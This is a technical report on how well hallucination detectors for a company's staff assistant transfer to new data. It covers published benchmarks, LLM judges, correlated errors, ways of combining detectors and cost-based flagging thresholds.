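At a fixed threshold, the false alarm rate stays the same because the correct answers haven't changed. Recall falls if harder-to-catch errors become more common.

A change in the base rate of hallucinations does not affect AUROC, recall or the false alarm rate, provided that the hallucinated and correct answers are otherwise similar to before. Precision, however, falls as hallucinations become rarer.

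A new generating model can cause any of these problems, because it may make different errors, make them more or less often, or write in a style that shifts the detector's scores. In RAGTruth, the hallucination rate for data-to-text ranges from 26% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 95% with LLaMA-2 13B. The rule that flags every data-to-text answer has a higher AUROC on GPT-4's answers (0.78) than on LLaMA-2 7B's (0.71). But its precision is only 28% on GPT-4's answers, compared with 86% on LLaMA-2 7B's, because GPT-4 hallucinates in fewer of its data-to-text answers.

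| What changed | Ranking (AUROC) | Recall and false alarm rate at a fixed threshold | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shortcut stopped working | damaged | usually damaged | usually damaged |
| Mix of errors | can improve or get worse | recall changes | changes |
| Base rate | unchanged | unchanged | changes |
| Generating model | can change | can change | can change |

If only precision has changed, the detector still works, and the team must decide whether its flags are still worth acting on. If the scores have shifted but still rank answers in the same order, a new threshold will fix the problem. If the ranking has become less accurate, the team needs new training data or another detector. The team can't tell which of these has happened without labelled answers from the new setting, so it needs to test the detector again whenever the model changes.

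### Hallucination neurons in six domains

Earlier research found "hallucination neurons", fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers, whose activity predicts errors on trivia questions. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested whether these neurons also predict errors on other subjects.

Five openly available models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each answered 1,000 questions from each of six domains. For each answer, every neuron's contribution was estimated by multiplying its activation by the size of its output weights. A logistic regression was then trained to predict errors from only the few most predictive neurons. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the five models.

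| Trained on | Trivia | Law | Finance | Science | Morals | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Law | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Finance | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Science | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Morals | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Code | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

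The classifiers' average score is 0.783 when training and test questions come from the same domain and 0.563 when they don't. Vaddi and Vaddi describe this as a loss of about 28% of the classifier's discriminative power. Since chance is 0.5, the classifiers lose more than three quarters of their advantage over chance. All five models showed a clear drop.

Law and science are a partial exception. On Mistral-7B, the law classifier scored 0.87 on science and the science classifier 0.85 on law. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both subjects involve similar logical reasoning. A simpler possibility is that the classifiers picked up something about the multiple-choice format, which both tests use.

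Some classifiers scored well below chance when tested on a different domain. With one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.21 on moral questions, so it ranked most pairs of right and wrong answers in the wrong order. Vaddi and Vaddi take such results as evidence that the same neurons can signal an error in one domain and a correct answer in another. But in both tests the model gives one of two verdicts. A classifier that had learned to recognise one verdict would also give reversed results if the model's mistakes were mostly "yes" in one test and mostly "no" in the other. Some of the test sets were also very small, with as few as 26 answers.

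The experiment is better evidence about detection than about the causes of hallucination. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a classifier with a different random seed, it selected only some of the same neurons, even within one domain. Switching off the selected neurons changed the hallucination rate by about 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The tasks are also very different from the staff assistant's, since an error in the finance test means misjudging whether a sentence is positive or negative. Still, a vendor's probe that works on trivia may not work on questions about pensions.

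### When each domain needs its own scale

A detector can also fail on mixed data even though it ranks answers well within each domain. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that measure the geometry of a model's internal states, such as how widely they are spread. They wrote simple questions with numerical answers about multiplication, the years of historical events, and how often a word appears in a sequence, then altered the answers in controlled ways. Some altered answers to "What is 46 × 53?" give a number other than the correct 2438, and a larger error represents a more severe hallucination. Others answer a different question or stop too early.

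According to a third-party summary of the paper by Yeats and colleagues, one geometric measure had an AUROC of 0.92 on the multiplication questions but only about 0.57 on all three subjects combined. Its typical score varied so much between subjects that the variation hid the difference between right and wrong answers.

A detector might give correct maths answers a score of 1 and wrong ones 2, but correct history answers 5 and wrong ones 6. It separates correct from wrong answers perfectly within each subject. But wrong maths answers score lower than correct history answers, so with equal numbers of all four kinds of answer, the pooled AUROC is only 0.75. Pooling therefore understates how well this detector works within each subject, whereas on the RAGTruth tasks it made weak detectors look good.

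Yeats and colleagues fix this by comparing each answer's score with the scores of slightly altered versions, such as the same sentence with a nearby number. An answer counts as risky if its score stands out from the others. According to the summary, this raised the pooled AUROC to 0.96. If a team knows which subject each question belongs to, setting a separate threshold for each subject might have a similar effect. The comparison is harder to apply to a paragraph about parental leave, because it is less clear how to alter a paragraph slightly than how to change a number.

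In the same experiment, matrix entropy detected incoherent, repetitive answers, but two other measures did worse than chance on them. A detector that works on wrong numbers may therefore be useless when the mix of errors shifts toward repetition.

### Nine fact-checking systems on four datasets

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) tests nine systems on four datasets of claims. It is the most relevant test of transfer because the company's main candidates also compare text with evidence. The claims didn't come from a language model, but the full systems work like a claim pipeline and label each claim as supported, refuted or undecided.

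AIC CTU and SANCTUARY, the most elaborate systems, placed first and second in a 2025 competition based on the AVeriTeC dataset. Longformer and the logistic regression were given the claim without any evidence, but Usmanova and colleagues trained them on each dataset in turn. The figures are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label.

| System | AVeriTeC (web claims) | SciFact (expert-written science claims) | ClimateCheck (social media) | ClimateFEVER (climate claims) |
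|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANCTUARY | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| AIC CTU | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with search results | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, claim only | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Longformer, claim only | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Logistic regression, claim only | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Random guess | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

SANCTUARY comes first on three of the datasets and is far ahead on SciFact. On ClimateCheck, however, it scores slightly below random guessing, and Longformer and the logistic regression score almost twice as high as it does. Two of the datasets have a fourth label for conflicting evidence, so scores on different datasets aren't strictly comparable, and the ranking of detectors within each dataset is safer evidence.

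The best systems on ClimateCheck use no evidence, so they must have learned another shortcut: certain words in a claim tend to go with certain labels. They also had the usual advantage over systems that weren't trained on the same dataset.

The systems that do use evidence had trouble finding it. ClimateCheck contains informal posts and has 394,269 scientific abstracts to search, while SciFact has 5,183. SANCTUARY's first five results contained 65% of the relevant abstracts in SciFact but only 12% in ClimateCheck. Bad search results were worse than none on ClimateCheck, where adding them to the same prompt lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by 19 percentage points. On ClimateFEVER, adding search results raised its accuracy by 20 points.

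When Usmanova and colleagues replaced the search results with evidence that people had selected, the two Llama models gained 14 to 22 points in accuracy. The researchers conclude that search is the main bottleneck. On ClimateCheck, search can't be the only problem, because a gain of 15 points would bring Llama 3.1 70B to roughly 50%, still below the 54% it reached with no evidence. The labels are also uncertain, and the researchers treat differences of less than about five points as noise.

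The staff assistant avoids part of this problem because its detector works from passages that have already been retrieved. A claim pipeline that searches a larger collection would still face it. As in the tests without evidence, any detector that is supposed to use a source can easily be checked by running it again with the source removed. If its score on labelled answers hardly changes, it probably isn't checking whether the source supports the answer.

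### The case for a detector that transfers

Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, dispute that detectors need training data from every domain. Their method, SpikeScore, examines how the conversation continues after the answer. They argue that the model is more likely to contradict itself or change its answer if the first answer was wrong.

The program asks a series of follow-up questions, and a SAPLMA probe gives each reply a risk score. By default there are 20 scores, including the one for the original answer. SpikeScore is the sharpest bend in that series:

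SpikeScore = largest value of |S(k+1) − 2S(k) + S(k−1)|

S(k) is the risk score at turn k. If five scores run 0.2, 0.3, 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, the formula |S(k+1) − 2S(k) + S(k−1)| gives |0.3 − 1.8 + 0.3| = 1.2 at the peak. For a steadier series of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, the result never exceeds 0.1.

SpikeScore doesn't change if a new subject raises every risk score by the same amount, because the increase cancels out in the calculation. It therefore handles the kind of shift that caused problems for the geometric measures, without needing altered versions of the answer.

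Deng and colleagues trained each probe on each of six datasets in turn and tested it on the other five. GPT-4o supplied the labels. The table gives the average AUROCs.

| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpikeScore | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| ICR Probe | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| PRISM | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| EigenScore | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
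| Perplexity | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| SAPLMA | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

SAPLMA on its own barely beats chance, which is consistent with Dubanowska and colleagues' findings. Using the same kind of probe to follow a conversation raises the score by about 0.2, but beats ICR Probe by only about 0.04 on two models and 0.01 or less on the others.

A detector couldn't have raised its score here by telling the datasets apart, as it can when datasets are pooled, because the figures for perplexity match the average of its scores on the separate datasets. In OpenHalDet, however, ICR Probe averaged only about 0.60 on the same four models, even after training on the datasets it was tested on. If another team's set-up can change a detector's score that much, small differences in this table are weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

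Deng and colleagues claim good performance across "diverse related domains", and "related" limits the claim. The six datasets cover trivia, common sense, reading comprehension, conversation and two kinds of mathematics, but every item is a question with a known answer, and the labelling method is always the same. The probe is always tested on answers from the same model it was trained on. None of the six datasets contains summaries, data-to-text or computer code.

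Even within this range, probes seem to do worse on data that is less like their training data. Probes trained on CoQA, a set of conversations about short passages, averaged 0.86 on the other five datasets with Llama-3.1-8B. In a separate test with six selections of follow-up questions, CoQA-trained probes for the same model scored only 0.73 to 0.74 on competition mathematics. If the two tests are comparable, the probes averaged about 0.89 on the other four datasets.

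Deng and colleagues also tested SpikeScore on answers based on retrieved passages, with probes trained only on CoQA. On RAGTruth it scored between 0.76 and 0.85, and ICR Probe scored between 0.74 and 0.77. This is the most encouraging result for an assistant that works from documents. But they report only one RAGTruth score per model, without separate scores for each task. Dubanowska and colleagues found that a rule that only recognised the task scored 0.71 or more on the same dataset.

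Deng and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a hallucinated answer will have a higher SpikeScore than a correct one at least 77.5% of the time. One condition is that the average SpikeScore of hallucinated answers is more than twice that of correct ones. They observed these conditions in their six datasets, but the proof can't establish that they hold anywhere else, so a team with a new kind of data still needs to test the detector on it.

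The company can't use SpikeScore with GPT-6 Astra because the probe needs the model's internal states. A version based on perplexity reached 0.67 to 0.72, but the company can't run that through Astra's interface either. Both versions require 19 more replies for every answer. Deng and colleagues found that accuracy levels off after about 15 to 20 turns, and that much longer conversations can make correct answers look unstable too. A team that runs its own model and can check answers overnight could try SpikeScore on a subject where it has few labels and compare the results with those of plain SAPLMA and perplexity.

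## Whether a stronger judge or a combination removes the need to choose

If no detector works reliably on new data, a team might try to avoid choosing one. It could pay for the strongest LLM judge available, combine the results of several detectors, or check everything with a cheap detector and send only the doubtful answers to an expensive one. Researchers have measured all three approaches, and each still requires the team to make decisions that depend on its own data.

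### Current models as judges

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Sol with five decision models. A decision model assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of verdicts and picks one. It is fast and cheap to run because it writes no text. The test closest to the staff assistant used 2,675 RAGTruth answers, and human annotators had marked 35% of them as hallucinated. Every judge received the source and the same definition of an unsupported claim.

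| Judge | Recall | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | Cost per 1,000 answers | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 94% | 29% | 83% | $4.10 | 2.0 |
| pplx (Perplexity) | 69% | 3% | 83% | $0.03 | 0.3 |
| JEV (TypeSafe AI) | 79% | 14% | 83% | $0.08 | 0.3 |
| d1 (Liquid AI) | 59% | 7% | 76% | $0.07 | 0.3 |
| clef (Cloudflare) | 40% | 3% | 68% | $0.41 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna, as a decision model | 98% | 70% | 64% | $0.16 | 0.3 |

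GPT-6 Sol, pplx and JEV have the same balanced accuracy but make very different errors. Suppose 20 of the assistant's next 1,000 answers are hallucinated. At their current error rates, GPT-6 Sol would catch about 19 of them and flag 282 correct answers, while pplx would catch about 14 and flag 31 correct answers. The better judge depends on which error harms the company more, so the company still has to choose even if it pays over a hundred times as much for a judge.

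Some of GPT-6 Sol's false alarms may be real errors that the annotators missed. There is evidence of faulty labels in another dataset, HaluEval. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare 15 LLM judges on 3,000 short answers with supplied evidence. One of the researchers, without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts, rechecked the disputed answers in a sample of 240. JEV and GPT-6 Astra had both disagreed with the label on 26 of these answers, and the evidence didn't support the label in 24 of those cases.

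With the original labels, GPT-6 Astra was the most expensive judge but not the most accurate.

| Judge | Accuracy on HaluEval | Fee per 1,000 judgments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.9% | $6.09 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.9% | $4.81 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.4% | $12.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.6% | $5.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | $5.04 |
| JEV | 87.3% | $0.04 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86.1% | $0.39 |

The fees are for a mixture of tasks, so judging HaluEval alone would cost a different amount. With the corrected labels on the 240 answers, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rises to 98.3% and JEV's to 95.8%, so the faulty labels understated the stronger judge's lead. But HaluEval's errors are artificial, so both judges may do worse on natural ones. Li, Miao and colleagues also ran most of the reasoning models at low effort, and more reasoning might improve their verdicts.

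Even a strong judge needs a source to check answers against. On 200 general answers without a source, GPT-5.4 agreed with human labels 56% of the time and GPT-4.1 mini 54%, although their average stated confidence was 0.96 and 0.94. Performance also depends on the subject. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) reports that GPT judges caught only 9.3% of the hallucinations in one set of mental-health chatbot answers and 1.6% in another. For the 9.3% result, the researchers had picked the threshold that gave the best F1, so a badly chosen threshold doesn't explain it.

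There is less evidence on how much the wording of the judge's instructions matters. When Li, Miao and colleagues reworded them for 48 examples, JEV's verdict changed on four, and no other judge's changed on more. Only 16 of those examples came from HaluEval. Liu, Xue and colleagues used one set of instructions for each type of error and acknowledge that they didn't test others. GPT-6 Luna's 70% false alarm rate could therefore be partly due to instructions that suit it badly.

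### Errors that the judge would make itself

Judges tend to accept wrong answers that match their own. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found that models share more errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. A stronger judge may therefore make fewer errors overall, but more of its remaining errors may match those of the model it is checking.

This matters for the staff assistant, which runs on GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Sol comes from the same developer. Its 94% recall on RAGTruth is a poor guide to how many of Astra's errors it would catch, because much older models wrote the RAGTruth answers. Giving Sol the retrieved passages reduces the risk, but Sol could still misread an ambiguous rule the same way the assistant did.

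Choosing a judge from another developer may help less than it seems to. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked judges to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, and all three were wrong on the same pair 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Picking the better response is a different task from checking one against a document, so the exact correlation may not apply to the company's judges.

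*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) offers weak evidence for having a different model do the second review. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model found about as many errors as the mixed pair, so the second model may have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was different.

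### What two detectors gain by working together

Suppose two detectors each have a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. If their errors are independent, both miss a hallucinated answer 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Flagging an answer when either detector flags it therefore raises recall to 96%, but it also raises the false alarm rate to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.

If two detectors each catch 80% of hallucinations, wrongly flag 10% of correct answers, and make independent errors, flagging an answer only when both detect a hallucination gives a recall of 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and a false alarm rate of 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Among 1,000 answers with 20 hallucinations, one detector alone would catch 16 and raise 98 false alarms. Requiring both to agree would catch about 13 and raise about 10 false alarms, while accepting a flag from either would catch about 19 and raise about 186.

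Detectors often find the same answers difficult. Each detector in the example misses 20 of every 100 hallucinated answers, and the combined recall depends on how many of those 20 are the same. If r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

0.2 × 0.2 + r × 0.2 × 0.8

| Overlap between the misses | Missed by both, per 100 | Recall if either fires | Recall if both must fire |
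|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (r = 0) | 4 | 96% | 64% |
| Half shared (r = 0.375) | 10 | 90% | 70% |
| As correlated as the three frontier judges' errors (r = 0.56) | 13 | 87% | 73% |
| All shared (r = 1) | 20 | 80% | 80% |

With a correlation of 0.56, more than half of the 16-point gain in recall disappears. If the detectors miss exactly the same answers but their false alarms are still independent, flagging an answer when either detector does gives 80% recall and 19% false alarms, which is worse than using one detector. Flagging an answer only when both do gives 80% recall and 1% false alarms, a large improvement over one detector, though shared false alarms would shrink that improvement.

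These rules can also help little even when two detectors rarely make errors on the same answers. On RAGTruth, GPT-6 Sol and pplx were both wrong on only 4% of the answers, largely because GPT-6 Sol tends to raise false alarms and pplx tends to miss hallucinations. Flagging an answer when either detector flags it would give a false alarm rate of at least 29%, the same as using GPT-6 Sol alone. Flagging it only when both do would give a recall of at most 69%, the same as using pplx alone.

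A combination also has to beat the simpler option of lowering one detector's threshold, which raises both recall and the false alarm rate without requiring a second detector. A fair comparison sets the pair's recall against the better detector's recall at the same false alarm rate.

### More votes, little more evidence

Voting extends the same idea to three or more judges. It made little difference in AuthenHallu, and newer tests also show little benefit. When Liu, Xue and colleagues took a majority vote of the three best decision models for each type of error, balanced accuracy rose by about one percentage point on factual errors. On RAGTruth, it fell below the best single model's, because two weaker judges can outvote a stronger one.

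Hossain and colleagues estimate how much independent evidence a group of n judges provides from the average correlation r between their errors:

effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The main group had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The average correlation between any two judges was 0.206, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5 independent judges. The three frontier judges provided about as much as 1.4. These figures describe how uncertain an average of the votes is, and they don't predict how accurate the majority will be. The majority vote of the three frontier judges was right on 93.3% of the pairs, slightly above their average individual accuracy.

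Hossain and colleagues also tried giving less weight to agreement among judges that tend to make the same mistakes. This sometimes helped when they created a known pattern of errors, but it did not beat a plain majority vote on any of eight datasets of factual claims.

### Turning scores into p-values

Combining detectors by vote discards information, because a score just above a detector's threshold counts as much as one far above it. Averaging the scores is difficult because detectors use different scales. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, put the scores on a common scale by measuring how unusual each would be for a question the model answers correctly.

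The method works in four steps:

1. Collect reference questions that the model answers correctly, and calculate every detector's score for each one.
2. Calculate the same scores for a new question. For each detector, count the reference questions that score at least as high, add one, and divide by the number of reference questions plus one. The result is a p-value, and a small one means that few correct cases look so risky.
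3. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
4. Compare each p-value with its own cut-off, which is strictest for the smallest. Flag the question if any p-value is at or below its cut-off.

For K detectors and a target false alarm rate α, the cut-off for the j-th smallest p-value is

(j ÷ K) × α ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)

The full formula also divides by a small safety margin, which this example leaves out. With four detectors and a target of 10%, the cut-offs are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. Suppose that, of 1,000 reference questions, 14, 19, 199 and 399 score at least as high as the new question on the four detectors respectively. The p-values are then about 0.015, 0.020, 0.20 and 0.40. The smallest is above its cut-off of 0.012, but the second smallest, 0.020, is below its cut-off of 0.024, so the method flags the question because of two fairly unusual scores, neither of which would have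 been enough alone.

The method needs no hallucinated examples for reference, which is useful when they are rare. It is proven to keep the false alarm rate below the target with high probability, if the reference set is large enough and its questions resemble the new ones. If they don't, a difference in typical scores between subjects could push the rate above the target.

### How robust the combined score was

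Li, Magesh and Veeravalli combined four scores, all based on 20 sampled answers to the same question. Semantic entropy and its variant, alpha semantic entropy, group the answers in different ways. The spectral eigenvalue score uses degrees of similarity in meaning instead of fixed groups, and lexical similarity measures how many words the answers share. The main tests used four open models and two datasets, CoQA and TriviaQA. The table gives recall at a 10% false alarm rate.

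| Detector | CoQA, lowest to highest of four models | TriviaQA, lowest to highest of four models | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined method | 57–71% | 82–91% | 76% |
| Spectral eigenvalue | 61–68% | 85–89% | 75% |
| Alpha semantic entropy | 56–71% | 78–90% | 75% |
| Semantic entropy | 51–57% | 76–87% | 67% |
| Lexical similarity | 40–73% | 30–57% | 53% |

The combined method had the best AUROC in six of the eight tests, and its AUROC ranged from 0.83 to 0.97 across all eight. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli describe it as uniformly robust across datasets and models. It protects a team from relying on lexical similarity alone, which did well on some CoQA tests and badly on TriviaQA. But the spectral eigenvalue score had a higher minimum recall on both datasets and an average only about one point lower. It also beat the combined method in every test on mathematics problems, for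 example by 92% to 86% with one model. A team couldn't have known in advance that this score would do so well, so the combination is still useful for reducing the risk of choosing a bad score, even though it didn't always improve on a good one.

The results don't test the guaranteed limit on false alarms either. The main experiments used 1,000 reference questions, which the researchers say is too few for the guarantee to apply, and they adjusted the cut-offs to produce a 10% false alarm rate. Recall changed little when they used 5,000, enough to meet the theoretical requirement.

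The labels weaken the claim further. A sampled answer passed if its ROUGE-L score against the reference answer was above 0.3, the cut-off that rejects long correct answers and accepts some short wrong ones. A question counted as correctly answered only if at least 18 of its 20 samples passed. If only 15 passed, the question counted as hallucinated, even when the answer a user would have seen was right.

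This rule favours the detectors under test because it counts questions with mixed samples as hallucinated, and all four scores detect disagreement among those same samples. Lexical similarity also compares the samples using ROUGE-L, which the labels rely on too, so its score and the label partly measure the same thing. The experiments therefore support the claim that the combination is fairly consistent at predicting whether repeated answers will match a reference by word overlap, but not that it is uniformly good at telling whether a particular answer is true. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli acknowledge that ROUGE-L may not recognise rephrased answers and suggest trying an LLM judge for the labels.

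The company has no reason to pay for 20 samples per question, but it could apply the same four steps to the scores from its entailment model and its judge. It would first need more labelled answers. With only six correct answers, the smallest possible p-value is 1/7 = 0.14, which is above both cut-offs for two detectors at a 10% target (0.033 and 0.067), so the method could never flag anything. The company would need at least 29 correct answers before a single very high score could trigger a flag, and many more for a stable false alarm rate.

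### A cheap detector first

Routing saves money by using the expensive judge only when the cheap one's confidence is below a threshold. In the system Li, Miao and colleagues tested, JEV judges every answer and gives a probability for its verdict. If that probability is at least 0.9, the verdict stands. Otherwise GPT-6 Astra judges the answer without access to JEV's verdict, and its decision is final.

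On the 3,000 HaluEval answers, JEV passed 17% to GPT-6 Astra. The combined system kept 99.8% of GPT-6 Astra's accuracy for 20% of its fee. The threshold of 0.9 was one of several the researchers tried on these same answers, so the result may be slightly optimistic.

Most answers never reach the stronger judge, so it can't correct mistakes that JEV makes with confidence. By the original labels, JEV was wrong on 171 of the 2,491 answers where its confidence was 0.9 or higher, although some of those labels are probably faulty. The stronger judge also can't correct errors it shares with JEV. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), cited by Li, Miao and colleagues, found that three low-priced LLM judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors when grading answers against a list of criteria.

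The share of answers sent to the expensive judge can vary widely at the same threshold. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs of responses about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, a threshold of 0.9 sent 65% to that judge. Matching GPT-6 Astra's accuracy there required a threshold of 0.99, which sent 90% and saved little. On general answers without a source, JEV's confidence was no better than chance at separating its correct verdicts from its errors, so no threshold would have helped.

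The second judge doesn't have to be expensive. On RAGTruth, Liu, Xue and colleagues had pplx pass its least confident answers to JEV. The pair reached a balanced accuracy of 84.6%, two points above GPT-6 Sol, for at most about 3% of the cost. They chose the share of answers to pass on that gave the best results on the same data, but choosing it on separate answers lowered balanced accuracy by at most half a point. GPT-6 Sol would be a poor first judge in such a system because it stated a confidence of at least 0.9 for 88% of its decisions across the five types of error, and those decisions included 69% of its mistakes.

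A first detector can be even simpler than a decision model. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) describes a word-ranking score that takes little enough computation to run on every output. On FRANK, a dataset of summaries, sending 10% of the cases to a more compute-intensive detector kept most of that detector's accuracy. The score is weak on reasoning errors, so an answer that draws a false conclusion from two correct rules might never reach the second detector.

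### What the company still has to choose

A judge that answers yes or no applies a threshold, even if the team never sets one. If the team combines two detectors, it also has to decide whether to flag an answer when either detector flags it or only when both do, or set a target false alarm rate if it uses the p-value method. With routing, the team also sets the confidence level below which an answer goes to the second judge. Published results can suggest a starting point for these settings, but the right values depend on the assistant's answers and on which error the company wants to avoid.

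The company can add pplx and JEV to its shortlist alongside the entailment model and a stronger LLM judge. If it runs all of them on the same labelled answers and saves each verdict and score, it can test every pair and routing rule later without paying for new judgments. It should count shared misses and shared false alarms separately, because they affect the two ways of combining detectors differently.

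Its ten labelled answers include only four hallucinations, too few to show whether two detectors miss the same ones. Two detectors with 80% recall each and independent misses would have an 85% chance of sharing no misses among the four. If they always missed the same answers, the chance would still be 41%.

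## What an imperfect detector can be used for

The company doesn't yet know how often the candidate detectors would be wrong about its own answers, but it can already work out how accurate a detector has to be for each possible use. A detector that is accurate enough for adding notes under answers may be far too inaccurate for withholding answers.

### Ten thousand answers a day

Suppose the company opens the assistant to its whole international workforce. The assistant now writes 10,000 answers a day, and 5% of them are hallucinated. A vendor reports 80% recall and a 10% false alarm rate for its detector. On the company's own answers, the detector might do worse, with 55% recall and a 25% false alarm rate.

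| | At the vendor's rates | At the worse local rates |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers caught | 400 of 500 | 275 of 500 |
| Hallucinated answers missed | 100 | 225 |
| Correct answers flagged | 950 of 9,500 | 2,375 of 9,500 |
| Precision | 400/1,350 = 30% | 275/2,650 = 10% |
| Share of passed answers that are wrong | 100/8,650 = 1.2% | 225/7,350 = 3.1% |

Without a detector, 5% of the answers that employees read would be wrong. Even at the worse rates, the detector reduces that share, but it flags more than a quarter of all answers, and nine out of ten flags are false alarms.

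### Which error matters for each use

| Use | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Figure to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the answer | an employee loses a correct answer | an employee gets a wrong answer | false alarm rate |
| Warn the employee | a needless check | a wrong answer with no warning | precision |
| Send the answer to a reviewer | a few minutes of the reviewer's time | the reviewer never sees the error | recall |
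| Have the assistant abstain | the assistant declines a question it could have answered | an employee gets a wrong answer | share of passed answers that are wrong |
| Estimate the hallucination rate | the estimate rises | the estimate falls | gap between the numbers of false alarms and misses |
| Compare two systems | none, if equally common for both | none, if equally common for both | whether the error rates are the same for both systems |

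Blocking is the harshest use. At the worse rates, it would remove a quarter of all correct answers without explanation. Abstaining is milder, because the assistant tells the employee it can't answer reliably and links to the relevant handbook pages. The company can therefore accept more false alarms, but employees will expect the remaining answers to be right, so the 1.2% or 3.1% matters most.

A warning leaves the decision to the employee. At a precision of 10%, an employee who checks ten flagged answers will find one error on average and may stop checking. In *GauntletScore*, a preprint about their company's fact-checking product, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) argue that false flags waste experts' time and teach people to ignore the checker.

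A reviewer can correct a false alarm, so false alarms take up time but delay answers only briefly. At three minutes per flag, review would take about 68 hours a day at the vendor's rates and 133 at the worse ones. Reviewers can't correct an error that the detector missed, so recall is the first figure to check.

When the company only wants to know how often the assistant hallucinates, a detector's mistakes can cancel out. A detector that misses 100 hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 100 correct ones gives the right total. The vendor's detector greatly overestimates the total, flagging 13.5% of answers when only 5% are hallucinated, and 26.5% at the worse error rates. The company can correct such an estimate if it has measured the detector's error rates on the assistant's answers.

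Comparing two systems by how often a detector flags their answers requires the detector to have the same error rates on both. Suppose the old version of the assistant hallucinates in 5% of its answers and the new version in 3%, but the new version writes longer answers, and the detector wrongly flags 13% of its correct answers instead of 10%. If the detector catches 80% of hallucinations in both versions, it flags 13.5% of the old version's answers and 15.0% of the new version's, so the new version looks worse even though it hallucinates less.

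### When a flag is worth its cost

The choice between flagging an answer and passing it depends on the probability p that the answer is hallucinated. Let F be the cost of flagging a correct answer and M the cost of passing a hallucinated one. The expected costs are

flagging: (1 − p) × F

passing: p × M

Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M. Adding p × F to both sides gives F < p × (F + M), so the company should flag an answer when

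p > F ÷ (F + M)

M is the extra harm of passing a hallucinated answer instead of catching it. If catching it takes a reviewer's time, the company should subtract the cost of that time from M.

A detector's score is usually not a probability, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that 90% of such answers are hallucinated. With a yes-or-no detector, the company can use the shares in the traffic table instead. At the vendor's rates, p is 30% for a flagged answer and 1.2% for a passed one. At the worse rates, the two values are 10% and 3.1%.

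Suppose the company blocks flagged answers, and blocking a correct one costs €3 because the employee has to look up the rule. The cost of a miss depends on the subject. A wrong answer about parking permits wastes a few minutes, a wrong hotel limit leaves an employee paying part of the bill, and a wrong notice period can cost an employee weeks of pay. The table assumes that the detector's error rates and the 5% base rate are the same for all three subjects.

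| Subject | Cost of a miss | Block if p is above | What the rule recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking permits | €3 | 3/6 = 50% | pass every answer, even flagged ones |
| Hotel limits | €60 | 3/63 = 4.8% | block flagged answers and pass the rest |
| Notice periods | €600 | 3/603 = 0.5% | let no answer through unchecked, even if the detector passed it |

The recommendations are the same at the vendor's rates and at the worse ones. For parking permits, a flagged answer is still probably correct, so blocking it does more harm than good. For notice periods, the risk in a passed answer is at least twice what the company can accept.

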